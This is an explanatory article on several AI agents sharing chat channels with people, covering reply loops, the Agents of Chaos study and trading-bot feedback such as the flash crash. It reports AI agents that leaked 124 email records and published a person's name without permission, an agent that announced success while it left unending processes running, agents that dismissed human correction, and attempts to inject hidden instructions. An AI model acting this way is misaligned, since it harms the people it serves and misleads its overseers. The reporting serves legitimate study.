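# Several AI agents in a live conversation with people

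## What changes when several AI agents join one conversation with people?

An AI agent is a program that reads messages, decides what to do and acts without a person prompting it each time. Most agents today run on a language model, a system like the one behind ChatGPT that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Until recently, people mostly used these systems one at a time, in a private window. Companies and hobbyists now also put agents into group chats and project channels, often several together. A shared space is any channel, page or market in which several agents and people see and react to each other's actions. Shared spaces existed before language models. Trading programs have long operated in markets alongside human traders, and bots edit Wikipedia alongside its volunteers.

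Definitions of an agent vary a little. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) requires an agent to plan and act towards goals over several iterations. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that an agent adapts its decisions to what it observes instead of following a set plan. This lets it handle more varied situations but often makes it less reliable. Verbs such as "read" and "decide" describe what these programs observably do and imply nothing about an inner life.

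### One message in a channel of six

Suppose a small software team has a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, with three people, Marta, Joel and Priya, and three AI agents. Tester runs the team's code, Scribe keeps the notes and Planner tracks the schedule. All three agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, files and other tools. At ten in the morning, Marta asks Tester by name whether the payment page still fails on older phones.

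Slack delivers the question to everyone. Joel and Priya may read it now or after lunch, but the software behind each agent receives it at once and runs a series of checks. OpenClaw's *Groups* lists them in order: whether the agent may act in this group, whether the group and the sender are on the owner's approved list, and whether the message mentions the agent. The event that makes an agent act is its trigger. Marta's message triggers Tester because it contains Tester's name. Planner also needs a mention, so its software does nothing further. Scribe's owner has switched that requirement off, so Scribe's model reads the question even though nobody addressed Scribe.

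Before Tester's model responds, OpenClaw assembles its context window, the text that the model will read. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. On every turn, OpenClaw inserts files that describe the agent's persona, operating instructions, tools and owner, as Shapira and colleagues explain. The window also includes Marta's question and recent messages from the channel, up to fifty by default according to OpenClaw's *Ambient room events*. Scribe's window holds much the same channel messages but different instructions, so two agents in one room do not work from the same text.

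It is less certain what Planner will know when its turn comes, because OpenClaw's documentation gives two conflicting accounts of what happens to messages that a mention rule filters out. According to *Groups*, the software stores them as context for later. According to *Ambient room events*, it drops them, and the agent only ever sees messages that mentioned it. An owner who wants to know what an agent has read is better off testing the agent.

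Tester runs the code and reports that the page fails on two phones out of five. It also tells Planner, by name, that Thursday's release looks at risk. This reply is a new message in the channel, so the checks start over. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, OpenClaw by default accepts messages from other bots on Slack, Discord and Mattermost under the normal mention and access rules. Tester's mention therefore triggers Planner, which suggests Monday. Scribe, which runs on every message, posts a note that the release has moved to Monday. At half past ten a timer starts Planner again, and it reminds the team to tell customers about the new date.

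Joel opens the channel at lunch and finds one question from a colleague and four messages from agents. In the last two, the agents treat a decision as settled, although no person made it.

### Mentions, every message, and timers

The three agents behave differently largely because they have different triggers. When an agent needs a mention to respond, whoever is writing decides when to bring it in. OpenClaw requires a mention by default in groups. On Slack, however, a reply to the agent also counts as a mention, and so does a message in a thread that the agent has already joined, unless the owner turns this off, according to OpenClaw. Agents can also mention one another, as Tester did.

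An agent that runs on every message needs a way to stay quiet. OpenClaw has a setting that lets the model read the conversation but keeps whatever it writes private unless it calls a separate tool to post. Owners have to choose this setting, which takes one line in a configuration file. If they only turn off the requirement that the agent be mentioned, OpenClaw treats every message in the room as a request, and by default the agent must reply to each request.

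A timer can start an agent's turn without any message. The best-known example is OpenClaw's "heartbeat". In the version documented in April 2026, the software started a turn every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. The model was instructed to read and follow a checklist, and to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The software deleted that acknowledgement before anyone saw it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat has since become an ordinary scheduled job instead of a separate feature, but a new installation still starts with one such job, a "Proactive check" that normally runs every thirty minutes.

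One agent can therefore take up to 48 turns a day, whether or not anyone is awake. Most of these turns never reach a group, because the old heartbeat sent nothing to outside channels by default and the new job reports to the owner in a private message. Planner's owner must have pointed a job at the team's channel. Once an owner does that, the conversation can start again on the half hour, even after every person and agent has stopped writing.

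Commercial products also mix these triggers. Claude Tag, a version of Anthropic's Claude that works inside Slack, answers when someone tags it. Quartz (2026) reported that it also has an "ambient" mode, in which it posts updates and returns to stalled threads without being asked.

### One chatbot, one user

In a private chat, the user normally sees each answer before anything else happens, and so has a chance to catch errors. In a shared space, one agent's output can enter another agent's context window before any person has seen it.

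OpenClaw's *Broadcast groups* describes an experimental feature that can run up to sixteen agents on the same incoming message. By default the agents all start at once, so none sees the others' replies before answering, and people may get several versions of one answer in any order. If the owner allows further rounds, the software gives agents a digest of the others' replies, with at most 4,000 characters from each agent and 16,000 in all, and tells them to answer only when they have something new to add. The digest contains final replies but no record of the tools each agent used. For example, an agent in the second round may read that a payment page fails without seeing the test that showed it.

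The conversation can also move faster than people can read. According to OpenClaw, its guard against runaway exchanges lets two bots trade twenty messages within a minute before it triggers. At fifty words a message, that is a thousand words a minute, roughly four times as fast as an adult reads. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a real case from the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents from several makers share a group chat. The agents began with a scavenger hunt for humans and within five minutes had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, an analytics dashboard and a schedule across 24 time zones, so a person who was away for those five minutes would have missed the whole planning stage.

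Human conversations also end because people get tired, bored or hungry. Agents don't, and Kozobarich counts this among their main uses. Agents can carry on too long, but they can also stop too early. One Village agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly promised progress and then quit 80 minutes early, and the Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents. Kozobarich thinks both problems can arise because agents lack a stable signal for when they have reached a goal. In a group of people, somebody usually notices that the talk has served its purpose, but a group of agents may have no member that does this reliably.

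Several agents may also make the same errors. Suppose three reviewers each overlook a certain fault one time in ten. If their oversights are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs, they all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviews add only the appearance of agreement. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since their instructions and context windows differ. Reid and colleagues' guide to analysing risk lists this problem as "monoculture collapse", one of six ways in which groups of agents fail, but does not estimate how often it occurs in working channels. Agents can easily end up sharing a model, however, as four of the six did in the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues.

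### People in the room

Much of what engineers know about groups of agents concerns closed teams, in which agents pass work to each other and a person sees the result. Reid and colleagues, who write about such teams, assume that one organisation configures every agent, and they focus on what happens between agents, mostly leaving people aside. Their central warning, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", also applies to a Slack channel, but their assumptions often don't hold there, because each agent may have its own owner and maker, and there may be nobody in charge of them all.

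People in the conversation can be misled while it is still going on. Joel may act on Scribe's note before anyone notices that it is wrong. People can also correct the agents, which they can't do in the same way when the agents work as a closed team. But a correction reaches an agent as one more message in its context window, alongside everything the other agents have written. In the AI Village, the agents once spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. Kozobarich reports that when humans told them so, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting and kept relying on their own shared record. She found that they usually accept correction without trouble, so the incident shows a weakness rather than their usual behavior.

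An approved list also gives an owner less control over who can influence an agent than they might expect. According to OpenClaw, its list limits who can trigger the agent but does not, by default, filter what the model reads, so a quoted message from someone off the list can still enter the context window.

People may not know which members of the conversation are machines. OpenClaw works through its owner's messaging accounts, and it notes that WhatsApp has no separate bot user. The other members of a family or neighbourhood group may then see a message under a friend's name that the friend did not write. According to OpenClaw, when several agents share a room through the broadcast feature, the software puts each agent's name in bold before its replies on Discord, Slack and Telegram, but not on WhatsApp. Software can also fail to recognise bots. The guard against runaway exchanges depends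 on the platform to identify them, and OpenClaw advises against using it on channels that do not do so reliably. Even on Telegram, which now carries messages between bots, the guard does not catch two bots that post only in the name of a channel.

### How ordinary this has become

By the end of 2026, a team could set up a channel like Marta's without writing any code. Anthropic released Claude Tag in June. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes Claude joining Slack "as a team member". Anyone in a selected channel can tag it, and it remembers relevant information from the channels it is in. Anthropic said that tagging Claude was one of the main ways the company itself gets things done.

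Two months later Slack (2026) introduced Slack Code, which creates a dedicated channel out of an existing conversation, carries the context over and lets colleagues join the same session as the agent. Salesforce (2026), which owns Slack, made it available on all Slack plans, where teams can work with agents including Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Vercel's agents. The announcement does not include a figure for how many channels have two or more active agents.

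*GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on use. The team, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, ran agents in real group chats for more than 350 days. Members call an agent with an "@" tag. The system has generated over a million agents, 97% of them for companionship and casual talk, and in highly active entertainment groups more than 10% of conversations involve one. About 65% of weekly active users were minors. Message volume rose by 28.8% in a comparison with groups that lacked the agents. However, the paper does not separate people's messages from the agents' messages, so it is unclear whether people themselves talked more.

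Shapira and colleagues, who ran their study in February 2026, noted that OpenClaw's security recommendations said its agents were not meant for several people to use at once. But OpenClaw's documentation now gives instructions for group chats on about ten messaging services.

### Five ways such groups go wrong

- Agents can answer each other without end, because each reply triggers the next one.
- One agent's mistake can become the belief of the whole group once other agents repeat it and people take the repetition for confirmation.
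- Over a long exchange agents can drift away from the topic and from their assigned roles, until one merely mirrors the other.
- Agents can crowd people out by taking over more and more of the talk, or of the influence on its result.
- Agents can act in concert, at the expense of people outside the group, although nobody told them to and they never agreed to do it.

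## Why do agents that answer each other get stuck in loops?

A reply loop is an exchange in which each agent's message triggers another's, with nothing to end it. Marta's channel avoided this because Planner acts only when somebody mentions it or its timer fires. Suppose Planner's owner drops the mention requirement, as Scribe's owner already has. Scribe notes that the release has moved to Monday, Planner confirms the date, Scribe records the confirmation, and Planner thanks Scribe for the record. Each agent is answering messages as its owner set it up to do, and each answer is a new message for the other agent to answer.

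The risk of such a loop depends on how many agents share the channel and how readily they answer.

### The reply number

If each of five agents in a channel has a 20% chance of answering any message from another participant, a person's message gets one answer on average. The other four agents send an average of 0.8 replies to that answer. Those replies lead to another 0.64, then 0.51, and so on, for an average total of five agent messages for each message from a person.

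To put this generally, let n be the number of agents and p the probability that an agent answers a given message. The reply number, R, is the average number of agent messages that one agent message sets off. An agent does not answer itself, which leaves n − 1 agents that might reply:

R = (n − 1)p

All n agents can answer a person, so a human message sets off np replies on average. These set off npR more, which set off npR², and the whole series adds up to

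np + npR + npR² + … = np / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At 1 or above, each round is on average at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections, which can keep spreading if each case causes more than one other. For five agents the formula gives these results:

| Chance of answering (p) | Reply number (R) | Average agent messages per human message |
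|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | no limit: the exchange can run away |

When R is close to 1, small changes greatly affect the number of messages. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.24, five agents produce six times as many messages. Adding an agent can have an even larger effect. At p = 0.20, four agents produce an average of two messages for each human message, and five agents produce five. With a sixth agent, R reaches 1 and the average has no limit, even though no agent's settings have changed.

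The averages also don't show how much exchanges vary in length. At p = 0.24, about a quarter of human messages get no answer, and a few very long exchanges pull the average up to 30. Even at p = 0.30, about 53% of exchanges die out by chance, and the other 47% never end. An owner who tests such a channel with one message is therefore slightly more likely than not to see nothing wrong.

With only two agents, R equals p and cannot exceed 1. If each agent answers nine messages in ten, a human message leads to 18 agent messages on average before the exchange ends. The exchange goes on forever only if both agents answer every message.

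If agents always answer when another agent names them and otherwise stay silent, R is the average number of agents named in each agent message. If every message ends by handing over to one other agent, R is 1, no matter how few agents are in the channel.

Owners can estimate R from a channel's log, because when R is below 1 it equals the share of agent messages that other agents prompted. The agents in Marta's channel posted four messages that morning. Marta's question prompted one, a timer prompted another, and other agents prompted the remaining two, so R was about 0.5. Four messages are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a month of messages might be enough.

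This simple illustrative model can overestimate or underestimate the number of messages in a real channel. It treats p as fixed, but a direct question makes an answer more likely and a message that settles the matter makes one less likely. Agents read the recent conversation, so p may also fall as a topic is exhausted, and an exchange that the model predicts will keep growing may stop. Software that collects several messages into one turn also reduces the total. The model leaves out two sources of additional messages: timers, which can restart a conversation that has stopped, and anything people write after the opening message. It also ignores the content of messages, although long exchanges change what agents talk about, and in a market each reaction can move a price.

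### Why agents keep answering

People in a group chat easily leave many messages unanswered. A language-model agent stays silent only if someone sets it up to do so, because the model produces text whenever the software starts a turn. Training teaches the model where to end a message, but judging that a conversation is over is a different skill, and the model could always add another sentence.

Shapira and colleagues ran into this problem with email before they tested any loops. They told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, but nobody specified when to stop, so it kept answering the same emails. They first asked the agent to find its own way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

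An agent can say it will stop and still keep replying, as another of their agents, Ash, did. A researcher whose name Ash had published without permission pressed it to leave the Discord server, and Ash agreed. It then announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, and only an administrator could remove it from the server. Shapira and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without a mute function. Each announcement also added a message to the channel that people or other agents could reply to.

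Courtesy probably adds to the problem. Developers train chat models to be helpful, and the models often finish with a question or an offer of more help. A person can easily ignore the offer, but to another agent it is a message like any other, and a polite reply is an obvious way to continue the text. An agent that is thanked may say "you're welcome" and add a new suggestion. Shapira and colleagues did not test courtesy on its own, but in their longest exchange between agents, a researcher had told both agents to add a follow-up question to every reply.

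A single model can also get stuck in a loop on its own. Because it continues the text in front of it, a phrase that has already appeared several times can become more likely to appear again. Citing earlier research, Shapira and colleagues note that developers have fixed this in many newer models. They add that models trained to reason at length can loop in other ways, for example by avoiding a correct but harder step.

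Finally, an agent relies on labels in its context window to tell which messages are its own, and if the labels are confusing, it may answer itself. In the model above, the number of possible repliers then rises from n − 1 to n, so one agent can keep a loop going alone.

### The false alarm and the four attempts

*Agents of Chaos* contains the most detailed public account of researchers trying to produce such loops. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. One agent gave 124 email records to a person who had no right to them, but an agent named Ash refused more than fourteen attempts to give it hidden instructions. The study reports no failure rates because it aimed to find out which failures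 were possible, and one example is enough to show that.

The loop experiments began with a false alarm. Ash and another agent, Flux, were writing back and forth, and their owner, Chris Wendler, panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more, so they had not been in an endless loop.

If the reply number R is 0.8 in a channel of five agents, the agents produce five messages for each human one and then stop. A person who writes after every fifth message can keep the channel busy all day, and anyone who sees only the agents' messages may mistakenly think that R is above 1. To find out, all the people can stop writing and see whether the agents stop too.

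The researchers then tried to cause a loop on purpose. In each of four attempts, someone who owned neither agent gave the agents instructions through Discord. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI.

The first task had an obvious end. The researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking for about three minutes at longer and longer intervals, reported that the files were stable, and correctly stopped.

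For the next attempt, the researcher designed a task that could not finish. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and also monitor that file for changes, so every check changed the file it was checking. Ash wrote two small background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, started them and announced "Setup Complete!" It did not get caught in a conversation about the task, but neither program had any condition for stopping. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and of processes that would be hard to shut down later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

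In the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects. Discord tagged Flux's messages with its user ID, and Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It concluded that either it was running in two sessions or somebody had duplicated its workspace, and it began posting its source code in public to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly described what was happening but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out the mistake by itself and ended the conversation.

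The last attempt was the only one in which the researcher directly ordered a reply loop, telling Ash and Flux to answer every message from each other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange began with a question about how agents should coordinate. In the model, this instruction makes p equal to 1 for two agents, so R is exactly 1 and nothing makes the exchange end. The agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

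### How nine days became one hour

Accounts differ on how long the relay lasted. In the first version of the paper, dated 23 February 2026, Shapira and colleagues wrote that it went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. They also wrote that it ran for more than a week before the owner intervened. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeated the figures of nine days and 60,000 tokens.

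Shapira and colleagues describe the same exchange very differently in their later web report, which omits the earlier token count. In this account, the exchange lasted about one hour on 8 February, and the agents ended it themselves by stopping the scheduled jobs that kept their relay going.

The shorter figure is more trustworthy because the team had gone back to the logs. On 22 February, the day before the date on the first version, Wendler proposed having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, check every case study against all the logs. According to Shapira and colleagues, Wendler supervised the check step by step over roughly eight hours. The website now links its account of the relay to the original Discord messages. The project also keeps a page of proposed corrections, Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*, with a label for any "paper claim contradicted by logs".

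The web report's account of the relay does not explain where the nine days came from. Someone may have counted the days since the relay began without checking whether the agents were still writing. The project's timeline puts the end of the study on 17 February, exactly nine days after the relay started. Flux's scheduled job might also have made the exchange look active when it was not. This is a guess, but the original numbers were odd anyway, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is only about 280 an hour, or roughly 200 words, which is very little for two agents told to answer every message.

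After the correction, the experiment no longer suggests that agents can't stop without help, as a nine-day loop that ended only when the owner stepped in would have. In the corrected account, two agents with explicit orders to keep replying stopped after an hour, and Flux had already ended its conversation with its supposed twin after six minutes. None of the four attempts produced an endless conversation. The background programs are better evidence of a lasting problem, since Ash reported success and moved on while they were still running. What happened to Flux's scheduled job is less clear, because the web report still describes it as indefinite but also describes the agents ending their relay jobs.

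Even the corrected result comes from one trial with two copies of one model. The agents' scheduled jobs often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, two days after the relay, so agents with reliable timers might have carried on longer. A person also started the exchange with a deliberate instruction. Shapira and colleagues treat this as a security weakness, since anyone who can write to two agents may be able to run up their owner's costs.

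At ten dollars per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost sixty cents. But a loop that costs little in its first hour can become expensive if nobody notices it, because an agent normally rereads the earlier conversation before each reply. If two agents exchange 100 messages of 200 tokens each, they write 20,000 tokens and read about 990,000. With 200 messages, they write twice as much but read four times as much, about four million tokens. The reading keeps growing this quickly until the conversation fills the context window or the software starts dropping old messages.

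### Repetition in teams of agents

The best evidence beyond a single pair of agents comes from research on closed teams. Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined such teams on coding, mathematics and general tasks and sorted their failures into fourteen types in three groups: faults in how a system is designed and how its agents carry out instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. The public dataset contains 1,642 annotated records of teams at work, according to *ToMAS* (2026), which reuses it. The records come from seven software frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, where agents play the roles of a software company's staff.

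Two of the fourteen types are close to loops. In step repetition, agents redo finished work without having learned anything that would justify it. In missed termination, they don't recognise that they have met the conditions for stopping, which leads to "unnecessary loops" in the definition used by *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

Agents in multi-agent teams fail most often by repeating steps. Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) summarises the version of the work that Cemri et al. presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of failures and missed termination, where agents fail to stop, for 12.4%, which together make 28%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the same two percentages and puts stopping before the task is complete at 6.2%, about half the rate of failing to stop.

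The percentages show how failures divide among the fourteen types, so the 28% is not the share of conversations that turn into loops. An agent can also repeat a step without exchanging any messages with another agent, and the repetition may not be why a task fails. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the same categories to its own agents and, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found step repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of searching for an answer. Missed termination is closer to a reply loop, because the agents carry on when there is nothing left to do.

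The models that Cemri et al. compared, GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, are also several generations behind those that companies were putting into group chats by late 2026. Newer models may be better at recognising the end of a task, although Ash and Flux, which ran on a model from 2026, still took an hour to end a conversation that had no purpose beyond the instruction to continue it.

Another difficulty is that the teams had a shared workspace and a central program directing their work, which agents in a Slack channel usually don't have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition requires such a shared process and doesn't happen when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong, because the email agent in *Agents of Chaos* had no central program or teammate and still repeated finished work, having kept no adequate record of what it had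 done. But the objection is a reason against applying the percentages to a channel like Marta's, where no central program can tell all three agents that the work is finished.

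## What did trading and pricing bots show about feedback between machines?

Markets also contain programs that have different owners and react to each other with no central program in charge. These programs leave exact records of prices and times, so researchers can reconstruct in detail how one program's reaction affected another's.

### The $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54. The cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. Eisen recalls in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he took this for a joke, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings. The next day, both prices had gone up.

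Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each rule makes sense by itself, though neither program had an upper limit on its price. A seller who undercuts a rival by a fraction of a percent has the cheapest copy and gives up almost no money. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy and resell it, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

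One full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. On the day of the discovery, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Its price after n rounds should therefore be

$2,198,177.95 × 1.268429ⁿ

After two rounds this gives $3,536,675.15, close to the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw. After ten rounds it gives about $23,698,697, which is $41 more than the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Rounding in the multipliers can explain the difference. Eisen gives no date for the discovery, but at roughly one round a day the ten rounds would have taken nine or ten days.

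The loop had probably been running for much longer. At this rate, a price doubles about every three rounds. If bordeebook's price had started at $134.97, where it returned after the peak, it would have taken about 41 rounds, or roughly six weeks, to reach $2.2 million.

The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1, the same threshold that applies to the reply number. With profnath undercutting by only 0.17%, almost any markup by bordeebook would have made them rise. If profnath had undercut by 25%, the product would have been 0.953, and a $100 book would have cost about $62 after ten rounds and kept falling towards zero. The sellers would therefore have needed a lower price limit as well as an upper one. The sellers gained nothing from their absurd prices, unlike programs that collude to keep prices profitably high.

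On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. Four days later the price was back up to $237.19, as Anderson (2011) noted in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. That figure does not fit the old multipliers exactly, so at least one seller may have changed its rule. But the reset had evidently not stopped the price from climbing.

Eisen and his friends also started thinking about how to exploit the sellers, since anyone who knew the multipliers could predict their prices to five significant digits.

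### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash" together. Their account, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted in edited form, starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time.

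By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about European government debt had already pushed the Dow down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual-fund company, widely identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell at 9% of the market's total volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had sold this many contracts in a day once before, using manual orders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell that day, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

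High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much at any moment, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 to 2:44, competing with the fund for the few remaining buyers. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes. The fund's program sold faster as the volume rose, and the price fell about 3%.

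The fast traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in those few seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, but enough buyers had come back to absorb its sales, and by then prices were climbing rapidly.

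*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to the loop between volume and selling. A simplified calculation shows when such a loop speeds up. Suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. The program responds by selling 9% of that volume, or 0.09k contracts, in the next minute. If k is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 further sales, and the effect fades. If k is above about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling speeds up until the program runs out of contracts. The fast traders raised k whenever they resold contracts to each other. Nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon, and the calculation ignores trades unrelated to the fund's selling.

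### Programs that behaved as usual

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether the fast traders' programs had malfunctioned, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted over 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how much it held, and classed sixteen as high-frequency traders. They then compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in the price.

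The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three ordinary days. On all four days, the sixteen accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. A slower group of about 190 accounts, which the researchers called market makers, never held more than 1,500. These limits caused no trouble on a normal day, but they no longer worked on 6 May, when one seller wanted to sell 75,000 contracts.

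Kirilenko and colleagues saw completed trades but not cancelled orders, and they do not claim to show that the fast traders caused prices to move. The market makers' trading pattern did change during the crash. Still, the finding is a warning about testing, because an engineer who had watched any of the sixteen programs from Monday to Wednesday would have seen nearly the same behavior that accompanied the crash on Thursday.

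### When a pause helps and when it hurts

The five-second halt was a circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity automatically when it passes a set limit. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange's software stopped all trades if a chain of automatic sales was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market then reopened with an auction that set a new starting price.

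In the market for individual shares, pauses had the opposite effect. Around 2:45, the sudden fall in prices triggered limits in many firms' programs, which paused their trading. People at these firms then had to work out whether the prices were real or the data was faulty. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many stopped trading altogether, although investors' orders to sell kept arriving.

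With the real buyers gone, some orders matched placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their starting levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. Many other trades at badly depressed prices stood, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

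In the E-mini market everybody stopped at once and could prepare for a common restart, whereas in the share market each firm left on its own while trading continued. The crash did not trigger the existing US market-wide circuit breakers. Within weeks regulators began a trial of a rule that paused trading in a single share everywhere for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

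The regulators credited the five-second halt with helping the E-mini recover, but the timing alone can't prove this, because Aldrich and colleagues found another event at almost the same moment. During the crash, reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had reached the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the halt may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The regulators did not think delayed data was the main cause of the crash.

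### The dispute over what started it

Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) alleged that another trader, the London-based Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the conditions behind it by spoofing. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao exploited programs whose reactions he could predict, much as Eisen had imagined. Many trading programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao's software placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, usually at least three price steps away from the best offer. Whenever the price moved, the software moved the orders too, on average within half a second, so almost nobody could accept them,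 but other traders' programs still reacted as if the supply were real.

In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In settling the civil case, he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least twelve days, including the day of the crash (CFTC, 2016). The trade publication Hedgeweek reported the court's findings that his orders that day were worth between $170 million and over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders.

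The court's findings do not establish that Sarao caused the crash. He agreed to them as part of a settlement, so no trial tested them. His software cancelled the orders at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. The court found that the price dropped by a little more than one step, on average, while the software was active, whereas the fall of more than 5% on 6 May was over 200 steps.

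Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini's full list of standing orders, millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no connection with later price changes, and judged it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. Their data fitted the regulators' original explanation, a huge and clumsy sale in a nervous market. However, they could not rule out that some programs had been searching for the kind of imbalance he created.

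The sale is the better-supported trigger, and Sarao may have made the market slightly weaker before it began. For the study of feedback, the trigger matters less than the state of the market. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that modern markets resemble nuclear power plants because they are "both interactively complex and tightly coupled", so a small disturbance can spread before anyone understands it. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash also depends on the state of the market, specifically on how many fast traders there are for each slower trader who buys and sells based on a view of what shares are worth.

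### One firm's faulty program

A trading disaster can also occur entirely within one company. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, technicians had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. Customers' orders of a new type then activated an old function on that server. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change to the code had disconnected the part that kept count. As a result, the function turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them.

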